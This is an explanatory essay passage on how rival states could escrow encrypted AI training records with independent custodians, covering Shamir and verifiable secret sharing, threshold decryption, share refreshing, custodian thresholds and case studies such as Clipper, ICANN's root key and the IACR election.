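Most of the 2015 group had worked on the earlier report, so their agreement with it is not independent confirmation. But one of their arguments supports the case for an AI archive. They said security engineers would normally keep extremely valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, and that only the police's need for speed made this impractical. An AI archive would not need that speed, because two governments that wait years to read a record can also wait a few weeks for custodians to travel with their shares.

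### Proposed repairs

*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Academies, 1996) observed that "escrow" soon came to cover many schemes quite unlike Clipper. Some of these schemes answered particular objections.

Silvio Micali, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed what he called fair cryptosystems. As Kilian and Leighton (1994) describe the scheme in *Failsafe Key Escrow*, users choose their own keys and divide them among trustees, who can rebuild a key if a court orders it. The scheme needs no special chip, so the cipher can be public. The trustees need not all be government offices, and each can check that its share is genuine. The US government took a licence for the technology.

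Bankers Trust, an American bank, built on Micali's work to design an escrow service for companies. Denning told Congress that the service could use custodians in different countries. That would have met the objection to relying on a single government much better than Clipper did. Of these commercial ideas, the Bankers Trust design is the closest to a shared archive for rival states.

Having several trustees offers little protection if they all come under new control at once. Bellare and Goldwasser (1996) pointed out in *Encapsulated Key Escrow* that a government may be trustworthy today, but its successor could collect everyone's keys from the trustees and begin reading all the country's email the same day. They wanted a system in which the authorities could open a few people's messages but would lack the resources to open everyone's.

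The cryptographer Adi Shamir had suggested depositing only part of each key, so that the government would have to find the rest by trial. If 48 bits were missing and the government could test a billion keys a second, trying all 2^48 possibilities (about 2.8 × 10^14) would take a little over three days for one key and about 8,900 years for a million. But the government could not verify that the deposited bits were correct. With some designs, it could also search for the missing bits before the trustees had released anything, and then open everything at once.

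Bellare and Goldwasser put the whole key into a "time capsule", a mathematical puzzle that takes a set amount of computation to solve, and split the capsule among the trustees. The trustees learn nothing about the puzzle until enough of them combine their pieces, so nobody can start solving it early. Each trustee can verify that its piece comes from a genuine capsule, that the capsule contains the right key, and that solving it takes no more work than the user claimed.

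The delay is a weak point for a long-term archive because it depends on the speed of computers. On Denning's assumption that computing costs halve every 18 months, they fall by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, in 15 years. A puzzle that once took a year would then take less than nine hours for the same money. The states most interested in AI records also own some of the world's largest computing centres. An archive may contain only a few dozen records that matter, and an enemy would willingly pay to open them all, even if the cost of opening a million phones might deter a government.

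### How far does the comparison hold?

Clipper's designers had to plan for millions of phones. Their equipment could program about 120 chips an hour, so a million chips would have needed almost a year of continuous work with officers from both custodians in the room. An AI archive might need only one new key for each large training run or each month of logs, few enough that the two states could watch the creation of every key and take apart the machine that made it.

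They could also give each record its own key, an approach Denning considered impractical for wiretaps. Opening the record of one disputed run would then reveal nothing about the others. NIST expected Clipper's escrow system to cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to operate. Guarding a few hundred keys should cost much less, though storing the records themselves may not.

Clipper wiretaps had to be secret, because a suspect who knew about one would stop talking. An AI archive would be opened with both states present. Each could send its own witnesses and keep its own copy of the logs, whereas Clipper's auditors worked for the same government as the police. The archive also wouldn't need a secret cipher. The NSA kept Skipjack secret to stop people from using it without escrow, but nobody would mind if others used the archive's cipher. Both states could agree on a published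 cipher that their own cryptographers had tried to break. It should have longer keys than Skipjack, which NIST stopped approving for new encryption after 2010, well before Denning's 36 years were up.

Development records should also be old by the time anyone has a right to open them. A checkpoint from several years earlier is probably far behind the latest models, so its owner loses less by revealing it. But this doesn't reduce the damage if a thief opens the archive during the war, while the records are still useful.

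Insiders would still be a danger to an archive, and might be a greater danger than they were to Clipper. An archive would employ fewer people, but the intelligence services of a country at war would try to bribe or blackmail them. Clipper's custodians could not operate the decryption computer, and the police who operated it could not open the safes. To reduce the danger, an archive could similarly separate the people who guard the key shares from those who handle the ciphertext.

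The archive would also be a valuable target, because one of its keys might open a working AI model, whereas a Clipper key would have opened one person's phone calls. Storing the key shares offline prevents a hacker in another country from reaching them over a network, but a burglar or an army could still take them.

The objection to custodians under one power matters most in a war. Suppose each of two independent custodians has a 5 per cent chance of giving way to pressure. The chance that both do is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. If one government controls both and has a 5 per cent chance of ordering them to open the records, the chance that both give way is still 5 per cent, so the split gives no protection against that order. Two ministries of the same neutral state would be no better than NIST and the Treasury, and two close allies might be only slightly better. The custodians would have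 to answer to governments that cannot command one another. But with an exclusive-or split, each of those governments could also keep the records closed permanently by losing or destroying its share.

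## How can a key be split so that no custodian can open the records alone?

An archive that has to survive a war needs a rule that still lets it be opened if some custodians are lost, such as requiring any three custodians out of five. Clipper's exclusive-or split doesn't allow this because it needs every share. Cryptographers call the more flexible arrangement a threshold scheme and write the rule as t of n, where t is the number of custodians required and n is the total.

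Only the key needs splitting. The recorded state encrypts each record once, with an ordinary cipher and a 256-bit key, and sends the ciphertext to storage. A checkpoint's ciphertext may fill many disks, but the 32-byte key would fit on a printed card. The same mathematics could split the record itself, but each share would then be as large as the record.

### A curve instead of 462 locks

Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) starts with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock, and each of the other six scientists must have that key. Two different groups can't lack the same key, because together they contain at least six people, who must be able to open the cabinet. Eleven people form 462 different groups of five, so the cabinet needs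 462 locks. Each scientist carries 252 keys, one for every group of five among the other ten.

Shamir replaced the locks with a curve. Two points fix a straight line, three fix a parabola, and in general t points fix a polynomial of degree t − 1. The dealer chooses a random curve whose height at x = 0 is the secret:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹

Here s is the secret, the dealer picks the other coefficients at random, and custodian i receives f(i). All arithmetic is modulo a prime p, which means dividing every result by p and keeping the remainder. The prime must be larger than both the secret and the number of custodians.

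Suppose the secret is 42, any three of five custodians may recover it, and p is 97. The dealer draws the coefficients 17 and 5, so f(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x². For custodian 3 this gives 42 + 51 + 45 = 138, which leaves a remainder of 41. The five shares are:

| Custodian | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 64 | 96 | 41 | 93 | 58 |

To recover the secret, three custodians use a formula called Lagrange interpolation. It multiplies each share by a weight and adds up the results. The weights depend only on which custodians take part, so anybody can calculate them. For custodians 1, 3 and 5 they are:

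- custodian 1: 3/(3 − 1) × 5/(5 − 1) = 15/8
- custodian 3: 1/(1 − 3) × 5/(5 − 3) = −5/4
- custodian 5: 1/(1 − 5) × 3/(3 − 5) = 3/8

Fractions also have to become whole numbers modulo 97. The fraction 15/8 stands for the number that leaves a remainder of 15 when multiplied by 8. That number is 14, because 8 × 14 = 112 = 97 + 15. In the same way, −5/4 becomes 23 and 3/8 becomes 61. The custodians then calculate

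14 × 64 + 23 × 41 + 61 × 58 = 5,377 = 55 × 97 + 42

and the remainder, 42, is the secret.

### Why two shares are useless

Suppose a thief steals the shares of custodians 1 and 3, which are 64 and 41. He knows that the curve is a parabola through those two points, but one such parabola exists for every possible secret from 0 to 96. Here are four of the 97:

| Possible secret | Curve that fits both stolen shares | What custodian 5 would hold |
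|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73x + 88x² | 43 |
| 1 | 1 + 7x + 56x² | 78 |
| 42 | 42 + 17x + 5x² | 58 |
| 96 | 96 + 42x + 23x² | 8 |

The dealer chose the coefficients at random, so all 97 curves were equally likely, and the two shares don't help the thief tell which secret is the real one. A faster computer would not help him, because his shares don't contain that information. The same argument works for any threshold t, because t − 1 shares always leave one curve for each possible secret.

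This protection covers the key but not the records. Someone who steals the encrypted records can attack the cipher directly, and the cipher's strength does depend on the attacker's computing power. If three of the five custodians secretly pool their shares, they can decrypt a stolen copy of the records, and the scheme leaves no trace that would alert the other two.

### When the dealer cheats

Each custodian sees only its own share, so it cannot tell whether that share lies on the same curve as the others. Suppose the dealer gives custodian 4 the number 94 instead of 93. Custodians 1, 3 and 5 still recover the correct key, 42, but custodians 1, 3 and 4 get 43, which does not open the records. A state that wanted its own records to stay unreadable could do this deliberately.

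*A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Feldman, 1987) showed how each custodian can check its share without talking to the others. The dealer publishes a disguised version of each coefficient, made by raising a fixed base g to the power of that coefficient, modulo a second prime. This is easy to calculate, but for primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to recover the coefficient on an ordinary computer.

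For the small example, 389 can serve as the second prime, with 16 as the base. Powers of 16 modulo 389 repeat after every 97 steps, so the exponents follow the same modulo-97 arithmetic as the shares. The dealer publishes

- C₀ = 16⁴² = 25
- C₁ = 16¹⁷ = 370
- C₂ = 16⁵ = 221

all modulo 389. Custodian number i, whose share is sᵢ, then checks that

16^(sᵢ) = C₀ × C₁^i × C₂^(i²) (modulo 389)

Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the right side equals 16 raised to the power 42 + 17i + 5i², and that exponent is the share custodian i should have. For custodian 3, the left side is 16⁴¹ = 269. The right side is 25 × 370³ × 221⁹, which is also 269. If the dealer had sent 40 instead of 41, the left side would have been 187, and the custodian would have seen that the share was wrong.

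When the custodians open the archive years later, they can use the same public numbers to check each share. A false share fails the check, and everybody can see which custodian submitted it. Clipper's exclusive-or split would not have shown who was responsible. Feldman's method also suits wartime because the dealer only has to send one public message, plus one private message to each custodian, while earlier methods required the dealer and custodians to exchange messages back and forth.

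The published numbers are a risk for an archive that must stay secret for decades, because a large quantum computer could work out the secret, 42, from C₀ = 25 without any shares. Pedersen's *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* (1991) removed this danger. In this scheme, the dealer draws a second random polynomial with coefficients b₀, b₁ and so on, and publishes gᵃ × hᵇ for each pair of coefficients, where h is a second base. Each custodian receives a point on both curves and makes a similar check. For every possible secret, exactly one value of b₀ would have produced the same public number, so that number reveals nothing about the secret, even to someone with unlimited computing power. Someone with a quantum computer could still pass off a false share as genuine, but that is a better risk for an archive to take, because a false share could spoil an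 opening but would not expose the key.

Most research on such checks assumes that more than half of the participants are honest, because one corrupt custodian then cannot stop an honest dealer from distributing a key. If two rival blocs each nominated half the custodians, they might not want to rely on an honest majority. *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority* adapts Feldman's method to groups in which most members may be corrupt.

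### Opening a record without rebuilding the key

In the basic scheme, one machine holds the whole key when the dealer creates it, and another holds it when the custodians put it back together. Clipper's keys were also exposed on the workstation that generated them. The state whose records are sealed can already read them, so there is no harm in it knowing the keys. But a spy who had tampered with either machine could take a key without approaching any custodian.

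The custodians can avoid the first exposure by creating a key jointly, a method Pedersen also described. Each one picks a random number, splits it among all five using its own random curve, and adds up the five pieces it receives. If the numbers are 10, 80, 33, 5 and 11, their sum is 139, or 42 modulo 97. Each custodian then holds a valid share of 42, though nobody has seen that number. All five should publish commitments to their contributions before anyone reveals anything, because otherwise the last to choose could influence the result.

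A key that nobody knows is useful because of public-key encryption, in which anybody can lock a message with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can unlock it. The five custodians publish 16⁴² = 25 as their public key. The recorded state encrypts a log with a fresh file key, here the number 100, and has to lock that file key so that only the custodians can recover it. It picks a random number, say 3, and calculates two values modulo 389:

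- 16³ = 206
- 100 × 25³ = 100 × 65 = 276

It stores 206 and 276 with the encrypted log and erases the 3. Recovering the file key requires dividing 276 by 65. Anyone who knew the private key, 42, could calculate 65 directly as 206⁴².

Three custodians can also calculate it together without rebuilding the private key. Custodian 1 raises 206 to the power of its share and gets 206⁶⁴ = 272. Custodian 3 gets 206⁴¹ = 327 and custodian 5 gets 206⁵⁸ = 81. Anyone can combine these partial results, using the earlier weights as exponents:

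272¹⁴ × 327²³ × 81⁶¹ = 65 (modulo 389)

Dividing 276 by 65 then gives 100. The shares never left the custodians' machines. This technique is called threshold decryption. Pedersen (1992) points out in *Distributed Provers and Verifiable Secret Sharing Based on the Discrete Logarithm Problem* that custodians who use a key this way do not compromise their parts of it, so they can use it again. Opening the log of one disputed training run reveals that log's file key and no other. Each custodian can also attach a short mathematical proof that it used its real share, so the others would notice a false partial result.

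Threshold decryption would make deposits much easier during a war. The state depositing the records needs only the public key, which it can collect in peacetime, so it can encrypt a new month of logs even if it has lost contact with every custodian. With Shamir's basic scheme, it would have to deliver a new share to each of five countries for every new key.

Threshold decryption is also vulnerable to quantum computers. An enemy could copy the stored numbers and keep them until a quantum computer could recover the private key from the public one. Shares delivered by courier do not have this weakness, as long as nobody publishes Feldman's numbers for them. The two states might therefore use threshold decryption for routine logs, which lose much of their value within a few years, and couriers for the most dangerous checkpoints.

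### Refreshing the shares

A spy service could steal three shares over several years. It could bribe a clerk in one country, break into a safe in another three years later, and wait for a third opportunity. Replacing the key would not help if the service already had a copy of the encrypted records, because the old key would still open that copy.

Shamir noticed that a dealer can change all the shares without changing the secret by drawing a new curve that meets the old one at x = 0. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) shows how the custodians can do this without a dealer. Each custodian draws a random curve that equals zero at x = 0 and privately sends every other custodian a point on it. Each then adds the points they receive to their old share and erases the old share.

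Suppose the five random curves add up to 30x + 11x². The shares change as follows, modulo 97:

| Custodian | Old share | Added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 41 | 8 |
| 2 | 96 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 41 | 92 | 36 |
| 4 | 93 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 58 | 37 | 95 |

The new shares lie on the curve 42 + 47x + 16x², so any three of them still give 42. For custodians 1, 3 and 5, the sum is 14 × 8 + 23 × 36 + 61 × 95 = 6,735, which leaves a remainder of 42. A thief who stole the old shares of custodians 1 and 3, and later the new share of custodian 5, would calculate 68 instead of 42.

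Refreshing the shares can greatly reduce the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a spy service has a 5 per cent chance each year of copying any one custodian's share, independently of the others. Without a refresh, it has about a 32 per cent chance of collecting at least three of the five shares over ten years. If the custodians refresh their shares every year, the service has to copy three in the same year, and its chance of doing so over ten years falls to about 1.2 per cent.

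A dishonest custodian could try to destroy the key during a refresh by sending out a curve whose value at zero is not zero. Herzberg and colleagues use Feldman's check to catch this. If one custodian accuses another of sending a bad number, the accused reveals that number and shows that it matches the encrypted message everyone saw the accused send. The others can then tell which of the two is lying and leave the liar's curve out of the sum.

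The custodians can also restore a lost share. If a missile destroys custodian 4's safe, the others add random curves that equal zero at x = 4 instead of x = 0. They send the disguised shares to custodian 4, which can work out its lost share, 93, but learns nothing about theirs. The same method would help a custodian that had missed a refresh because of a blockade.

Herzberg and colleagues assume conditions that would be hard to meet in a war. The custodians must share a clock and a channel that delivers every message to all of them at once. The enemy must control fewer than half of them in any period, and a custodian compromised during a refresh counts toward that limit in both the period before and the period after. The custodians must also erase their old shares completely. Clipper's custodians kept four copies of each share in two safes, and with backups like those, a thief could rebuild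 the key from one forgotten copy per country.

To refresh its share, a custodian has to take it out of the safe and use a machine that exchanges messages with four other countries, which gives hackers a way in. Herzberg and colleagues suggest refreshing every day or every week, which makes sense for servers that are always online. For shares kept in safes, refreshing once or twice a year by courier seems more sensible, though the custodians might have to skip a refresh when travel is dangerous.

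In *Efficient Dynamic-Resharing “Verifiable Secret Sharing” Against Mobile Adversary* (1995), Alon, Galil and Yung designed a scheme to withstand an attacker who may eventually control every trustee, but only a limited number at once. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel later described attacks on some earlier schemes for refreshing verifiable shares, along with changes that prevent them. Two governments should therefore prefer a recent design that cryptographers on both sides have tried to break.

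### Replacing custodians

During a long war, a custodian may go bankrupt, join one side or lose its territory. The remaining custodians can pass the secret to a new group without reassembling it. Suppose custodians 1, 3 and 5 carry out the transfer. Each treats its own share as a secret and splits it among the new group with a fresh random curve. A new custodian receives one piece from each of them, multiplies the three pieces by the weights 14, 23 and 61 respectively, and adds the results to get its new share, which is 42. The new group can have a different size and threshold, so an archive could change from three of five to four of seven.

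The new custodians must check both that each old custodian split its share correctly and that the share was genuine. *Verifiable Secret Redistribution* (Wong and Wing, 2001) extended Feldman's check to this procedure and showed that valid pieces can still produce invalid new shares, because an old custodian could correctly split a number that was never its share. The public numbers from the original deal can prove that each old share was genuine.

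The transfer does not disable the old shares. Any three former custodians who keep theirs can still rebuild the key, and nobody can prove that a file no longer exists. If one custodian turns hostile, the others can make its old share useless by destroying their own. But a transfer comes too late if most of the group is already under hostile control.

### NIST's call for threshold schemes

Splitting a key with Shamir's scheme is simple and well understood, but threshold decryption that resists both quantum computers and dishonest custodians is much less mature. The American standards institute NIST, which held one share of every Clipper key, is now collecting designs for this kind of cryptography. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) set out the rules in January. Teams first preview their design and later submit a specification, open-source code and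 test results that outside experts can examine.

By October 2026 the call had attracted 60 previews in three rounds, according to NIST (2026). Forty cover digital signatures, and only seven cover the public-key encryption that an archive would use. Amber and Adamas, two of the seven, use lattice mathematics, which most cryptographers expect to resist quantum computers. THQC, another of the seven, splits the decryption key of a method NIST has chosen for standardisation. Other teams proposed tools for joint key generation (TORTL) and verifiable sharing (PiVer).

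The original timetable set a deadline of 19 October 2026 for complete packages and scheduled NIST's first report for about 2027. NIST has since put off confirming the package deadlines until after the last preview talks, on 13 October, so the report may come later too. In it, NIST will describe the submitted designs and assess whether to study some of them further, so an official standard is probably years away. NIST also plans to stop allowing its older, quantum-vulnerable public-key methods by 2035, so an archive that began with one of them might still be in use after the method is no longer approved.

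Some of the rules fit an archive poorly. Each team must prove that its scheme protects the key against custodians who break the protocol, but Brandão and Peralta accept schemes that let such a custodian abort an operation if availability is not critical. Availability is critical for an archive, because a custodian who could abort every decryption could veto the opening. Teams must also discuss how custodians could recover from gradual break-ins, but they need not supply a method. A payment company can replace a compromised key within days, but replacing an archive's key does not help once an enemy has copied the ciphertext, because the old key still opens the copy.

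China might not want to rely on an American agency's choice. But the packages will be public, so Chinese cryptographers could test the designs themselves or combine one with a scheme of their own.

A team may also assume that whoever encrypted the data did so honestly. Brandão and Peralta give the example of a decryption scheme whose security proof holds only for honestly produced ciphertext. A company protecting its own files could reasonably make that assumption, but in an AI agreement, the party that encrypts the records is the one under suspicion.

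### Does the ciphertext contain the true records?

With Feldman's check, custodians can confirm that they will recover the same secret whichever shares they combine, but not that this secret is the key to the records. A state whose development is being recorded could split a random number instead of the key, or encrypt a false log under the correct key, and every custodian would still report a valid share. Generating the key jointly does not help either, because the state still chooses what to encrypt.

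Early commitments close part of this gap. If the inspectors' own devices hash the logs as the data centre writes them, a log that the state rewrites before depositing it will not match its hash once decrypted. A commitment made only at deposit is much weaker, because the state could be committing to a log it has already falsified.

The hashes are useless until somebody opens the deposits, so the two states need to open some deposits in peacetime. They could choose which ones using random numbers that neither side controls, and only after the ciphertext is in storage, so that the recorded state cannot prepare the right ones. Three custodians send their partial results to an isolated computer that both sides have inspected. It recovers the file key, decrypts the log, compares it with the earlier hash and reports only whether they match, so the inspecting state learns nothing else about the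 log. The test would also show whether the custodians can still be reached, their shares work and the disks are readable.

Random tests can still miss a single false deposit. An archive with only a few dozen important records could test most of them, but each test brings three custodians together and puts a decrypted record on a machine that a spy might have compromised.

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The recorded state could use one to prove that a ciphertext contains data that match an earlier hash, and that the custodians' private key will open it. A custodian could then check a deposit without opening it, even during a war, when test openings would be impossible. The computation required grows with the size of the file, so the method might suit a short log but would probably be impractical for a checkpoint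 of several terabytes.

A good record of each step would make a false deposit harder to explain away after the war. Each custodian of the ciphertext could sign a receipt containing the file's hash when it arrives. If the stored file still has the same hash, nobody has damaged or altered it since. If the partial results pass their checks, the custodians have used the right shares. If the file still decrypts to noise, the fault must lie with whoever encrypted it. This would be much better than the situation at Karaj, where nobody could show whether an explosion or an official had removed the missing recording unit. The recorded state could still blame a software error, but that would be less convincing if the same software had passed dozens of tests before the war.

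None of this helps if the logs were already false when the inspectors' device hashed them, which is more likely once the inspectors have left. The inspectors could then detect the false entries only by comparing the logs with other evidence, such as checkpoints and power consumption.

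## How many custodians should there be, and how many must agree?

In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), an academic society for encryption researchers, had to void its own election because nobody could decrypt the votes. Three trustees each held part of the key, and the voting system, Helios, needed all three parts, but one trustee had lost his. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) quotes the society's explanation, "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The trustee was Moti Yung, an expert who had helped design the 1995 scheme to protect shares from an attacker who may eventually reach every trustee.

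The society had required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude to read people's votes or decide the result. It then repeated the election for seven posts and lowered the requirement to two of the three, according to heise online's *WTF*. It also promised a clear procedure for handling the keys.

Under the new rule, two trustees can collude, which the old rule was meant to prevent. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security suggested requiring three of five trustees instead. That would stop two trustees from colluding and let the society count the votes even if it lost two keys. The IACR's members lost some time but could vote again, whereas wartime AI development records could not be replaced if lost keys made them unreadable.

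### The trade-off between loss and wrongful opening

If any t of n custodians can open the records, any t of them can also open them wrongly together. If n − t + 1 of them refuse or lose their shares, the records stay shut permanently. The two numbers, t and n − t + 1, always add up to n + 1. They were 3 and 1 under the IACR's old rule, and are 2 and 2 under the new one. Changing the threshold therefore trades protection against one danger for protection against the other, while adding custodians can improve both.

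Suppose each custodian has a 0.2 chance of failing, which means that it loses its share or refuses to use it. Suppose it also has a 0.1 chance of being compromised, so that its share reaches somebody with no right to it. If each custodian's fate is independent of the others', the chances are:

| Rule | Permanent loss | Wrongful opening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 3 of 3 | 48.8% | 0.1% |
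| 2 of 3 | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 7 | 3.3% | 0.27% |
| 5 of 7 | 14.8% | 0.02% |

Under a 2-of-3 rule, for example, the records are lost if at least two custodians fail. The chance that one particular pair fails while the third custodian survives is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. There are three such pairs, so the chance that exactly two custodians fail is 0.096. The chance that all three fail is 0.2³ = 0.008, so the total chance of losing the records is 0.104, or 10.4 per cent.

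The inputs are illustrative because too few archives of this kind have existed to estimate real ones, so the comparisons are more useful than the numbers. Requiring every custodian to agree makes the archive more than twice as likely to be lost as giving it to a single custodian. Requiring four of seven custodians to agree is better on both counts than requiring two of three.

Seven of thirteen would be better still, with a 0.7 per cent chance of loss and a 0.01 per cent chance of wrongful opening. But two rivals would struggle to agree on even seven custodians, and the thirteenth would probably be less reliable than the first. The calculation leaves out both problems, so it favours having as many custodians as possible.

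With these inputs, requiring five of the seven custodians to agree is better than requiring four only if a wrongful opening would do at least about 45 times as much harm as losing the records. That may be true of a checkpoint that contains a working model, but hardly of an old log of chip use. Since each group of records can have its own key, the two states could require five custodians for checkpoints and four for logs. The table overstates the danger of exposure, because a thief who rebuilds the key still needs a copy of the encrypted records.

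### The people who guard the internet's root key

Independent guardians have held a split key for the domain name system since 2010. Computers use this directory to turn website names into numerical addresses, and a signing key at the top of it, called the root key, lets them detect forged entries. ICANN, the American non-profit that coordinates the directory, keeps the root key in tamper-resistant machines at two secure sites, in Virginia and California. It also keeps encrypted backups in case the machines fail.

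Opening those backups takes five of seven shares. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), which governs the ICANN department responsible for the directory's top level, requires the shareholders to come from separate organisations. None may be affiliated with ICANN, its subsidiary that operates the key, or Verisign, the company that publishes the signed directory. ICANN's original plan (2010) also excluded anyone affiliated with the US Department of Commerce, which then oversaw ICANN's work on the directory. Clipper's two custodians were not independent of the government they served.

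IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the seven shareholders. Two are American, and the others come from China, the Czech Republic, Denmark, New Zealand and Trinidad and Tobago. Three have served since 2010, and the other four replaced earlier holders. One of those earlier holders was Dan Kaminsky, an American security researcher who died in 2021, and the list shows no successor until 2022. A rule that required all seven shares could have failed during that gap.

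Each share is stored on a smart card, which IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* recommends keeping in a safe deposit box at a local bank. Once a year, shareholders typically send IANA a photograph of the card beside a secret phrase that IANA has given them, which shows that the picture is new. If more than one share goes missing, IANA will start planning to split the key again. A photograph cannot show that the card still works, so IANA may also recall a shareholder to test the card, according to *Trusted Community Representative Roles*.

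An AI archive could copy the yearly check and the rule about affiliations, but it should be wary of copying the five-of-seven threshold. That threshold is reasonable for the root key because the cards are a last resort. If three cardholders lost their cards, the working machines would still hold the key, and ICANN could issue new cards. If an archive's key existed only as shares, losing three of the seven would make the key unrecoverable.

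### When custodians fail together

The root key's day-to-day custodians nearly failed together in 2020. To use the key, ICANN needs three of the seven "crypto officers" assigned to a site. Their credentials are kept in safe deposit boxes at ICANN's facility, and the officers carry the keys to the boxes. ICANN had chosen officers from all over the world to make collusion difficult, but the pandemic stopped them from travelling.

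The signatures already issued would run out in July. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) set out four options, starting with an ordinary ceremony in Virginia. The second was a ceremony with only American officers, but just three of the seven lived in the United States, so one illness would have prevented it. The third was to use only staff from the Los Angeles area. The last was to stop signing the directory, which carried a high risk of widespread internet failures.

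ICANN chose the third option. Four officers sent their box keys to staff members, who stood in for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). The officers took part by video. ICANN had also considered drilling open the deposit boxes, and Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that opening them without the officers would destroy confidence in the whole arrangement. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, the staff planned to produce nine months of signatures instead of three, so that nobody would have to meet again that year.

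The arrangement got ICANN through the pandemic, but because ICANN could have drilled open the boxes, the officers could not really have stopped it from using the key. Custodians of AI records should keep their shares on their own premises. They should also be cautious about emergency procedures for proceeding without absent custodians, since a government at war could create the emergency.

Shared equipment can fail too. In March 2026 the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt could not open its electronic ballot box, which contained 2,048 votes. Officials tried three USB sticks with the correct code and none worked, a spokesperson said in Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026). If each stick had a 1 per cent chance of failing on its own, all three would fail together about one time in a million, so the failures probably had a common cause.

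Explanations differ. In SRF's *E-Voting-Panne*, a security expert suspects a mistake in the canton's offices and mentions that people often forget the expiry date of an electronic key. In Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026), a researcher who has spent years looking for flaws in the voting system infers that the sticks held the electoral board's passwords, and suspects that someone deliberately entered wrong PINs until the sticks erased themselves. That is conjecture, though prosecutors did open an investigation into suspected electoral fraud.

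If all seven custodians stored their shares on the same model of device, one fault in that model could affect every share, however far apart the custodians lived. They should buy from different manufacturers and test the devices every year. IANA removes a smaller risk, a forgotten PIN, by printing the PIN for all its smart cards, 11223344, in its public policy. The cards' security depends on who holds them, not on keeping the PIN secret.

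War would be a much larger common cause. Allies tend to enter a war together, impose the same sanctions and come under attack from the same enemy. Suppose three of the seven custodians belong to one bloc and the other four are still independent, with the same chances as before:

| Rule | Chance of loss if the bloc withdraws | Chance of wrongful opening if the bloc hands over its shares |
|---|---|---|
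| 3 of 7 | 18% | certain |
| 4 of 7 | 59% | 34% |
| 5 of 7 | certain | 5% |

Once the bloc withdraws, a four-of-seven rule needs all four remaining custodians. The chance that all of them are still working is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, which leaves a 59 per cent chance of losing the records. Even a one-in-ten chance of withdrawal raises the overall chance of loss from 3.3 to about 8.9 per cent.

If three custodians act as a bloc, they can open the records by themselves when the threshold is low or keep them closed when it is high, and no threshold prevents both. The two states would do better to avoid such a bloc when they choose the custodians, and they should judge each candidate partly by whom it would follow in a war. Switzerland and Luxembourg, for instance, might well give way to the same pressure.

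### Counting blocs as well as heads

The rule need not treat all custodians alike. Cryptographers call the list of groups that can open a secret its access structure. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) uses the general definition, under which authorised groups can rebuild the secret and all others learn nothing about it. The access structure could be "any four of seven" or "any four of seven, including at least one from each camp".

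Suppose the United States and China each nominate two custodians and agree on three neutral ones, and recovering the key requires four custodians, including a nominee from each side. Of the 35 possible groups of four, 25 qualify. To enforce this rule, the dealer breaks the key into three numbers that add up to it. In the small example with a key of 42 and arithmetic modulo 97, the numbers could be 80, 90 and 66, since their sum, 236, leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 97. Both American nominees receive the 80, and both Chinese nominees receive the 90. The dealer splits the 66 among all seven custodians with an ordinary four-of-seven curve. A group without a nominee from each side lacks at least one of the three numbers and learns nothing about the key.

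The extra condition protects each belligerent from the neutral custodians as well as from its enemy. If any four of the seven shares were enough, China could open American records with the shares of its own two nominees and two of the neutrals. Under the extra condition, it would still need a share from an American nominee, even if it controlled all three neutrals. But if both American nominees refused, no one could open the records. Even if no one refuses, the chance of losing the records rises from 3.3 to 9.2 per cent, because they are now also lost whenever one camp loses both its shares.

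Another structure divides nine custodians into three groups of three: one friendly to the United States, one friendly to China and one neutral. A group agrees when two of its members do, and any two groups can open the records, so neither belligerent has a veto it could use to suppress the evidence. If one group withdraws entirely, the chance of losing the records is about 20 per cent, compared with 34 per cent under a rule that requires any five of the nine custodians to agree.

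The neutral and Chinese groups could together open American records during the war, and the American group couldn't stop them. Washington would be relying on two out of three neutral custodians, and Beijing would be in the same position. Whether the two governments would accept that depends on how dangerous the records are. They might accept it for logs but not for checkpoints.

### Should a belligerent hold a share that nobody can do without?

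The state whose records are in the archive has reason to want an indispensable share of the key, because its enemy could then corrupt every custodian and still not read the records. But that share would also put the state back in Iran's position, where it could refuse access for as long as it liked. That would defeat much of the purpose of sending the records abroad.

It would be safer for the inspecting state to hold a veto, since it normally wants the records open. But an archive showing that a rival had kept its word could embarrass a government that had accused the rival of cheating, and perhaps gone to war over the accusation. After 2003, the American government had little to gain from further proof that Iraq had no prohibited weapons. If the recorded state's own copies had survived, it could publish them and let everyone check them against the earlier commitments. If the war had destroyed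 them, the inspecting state could use its veto to stop the recorded state from clearing its name.

In a mutual agreement, each side could hold a key share without which its own records could not be opened, so that neither could read the other's records while refusing to show its own. That might encourage both to open up. But if both governments had cheated, they could both keep their records sealed, even though other countries might have good reason to want to know what was in them.

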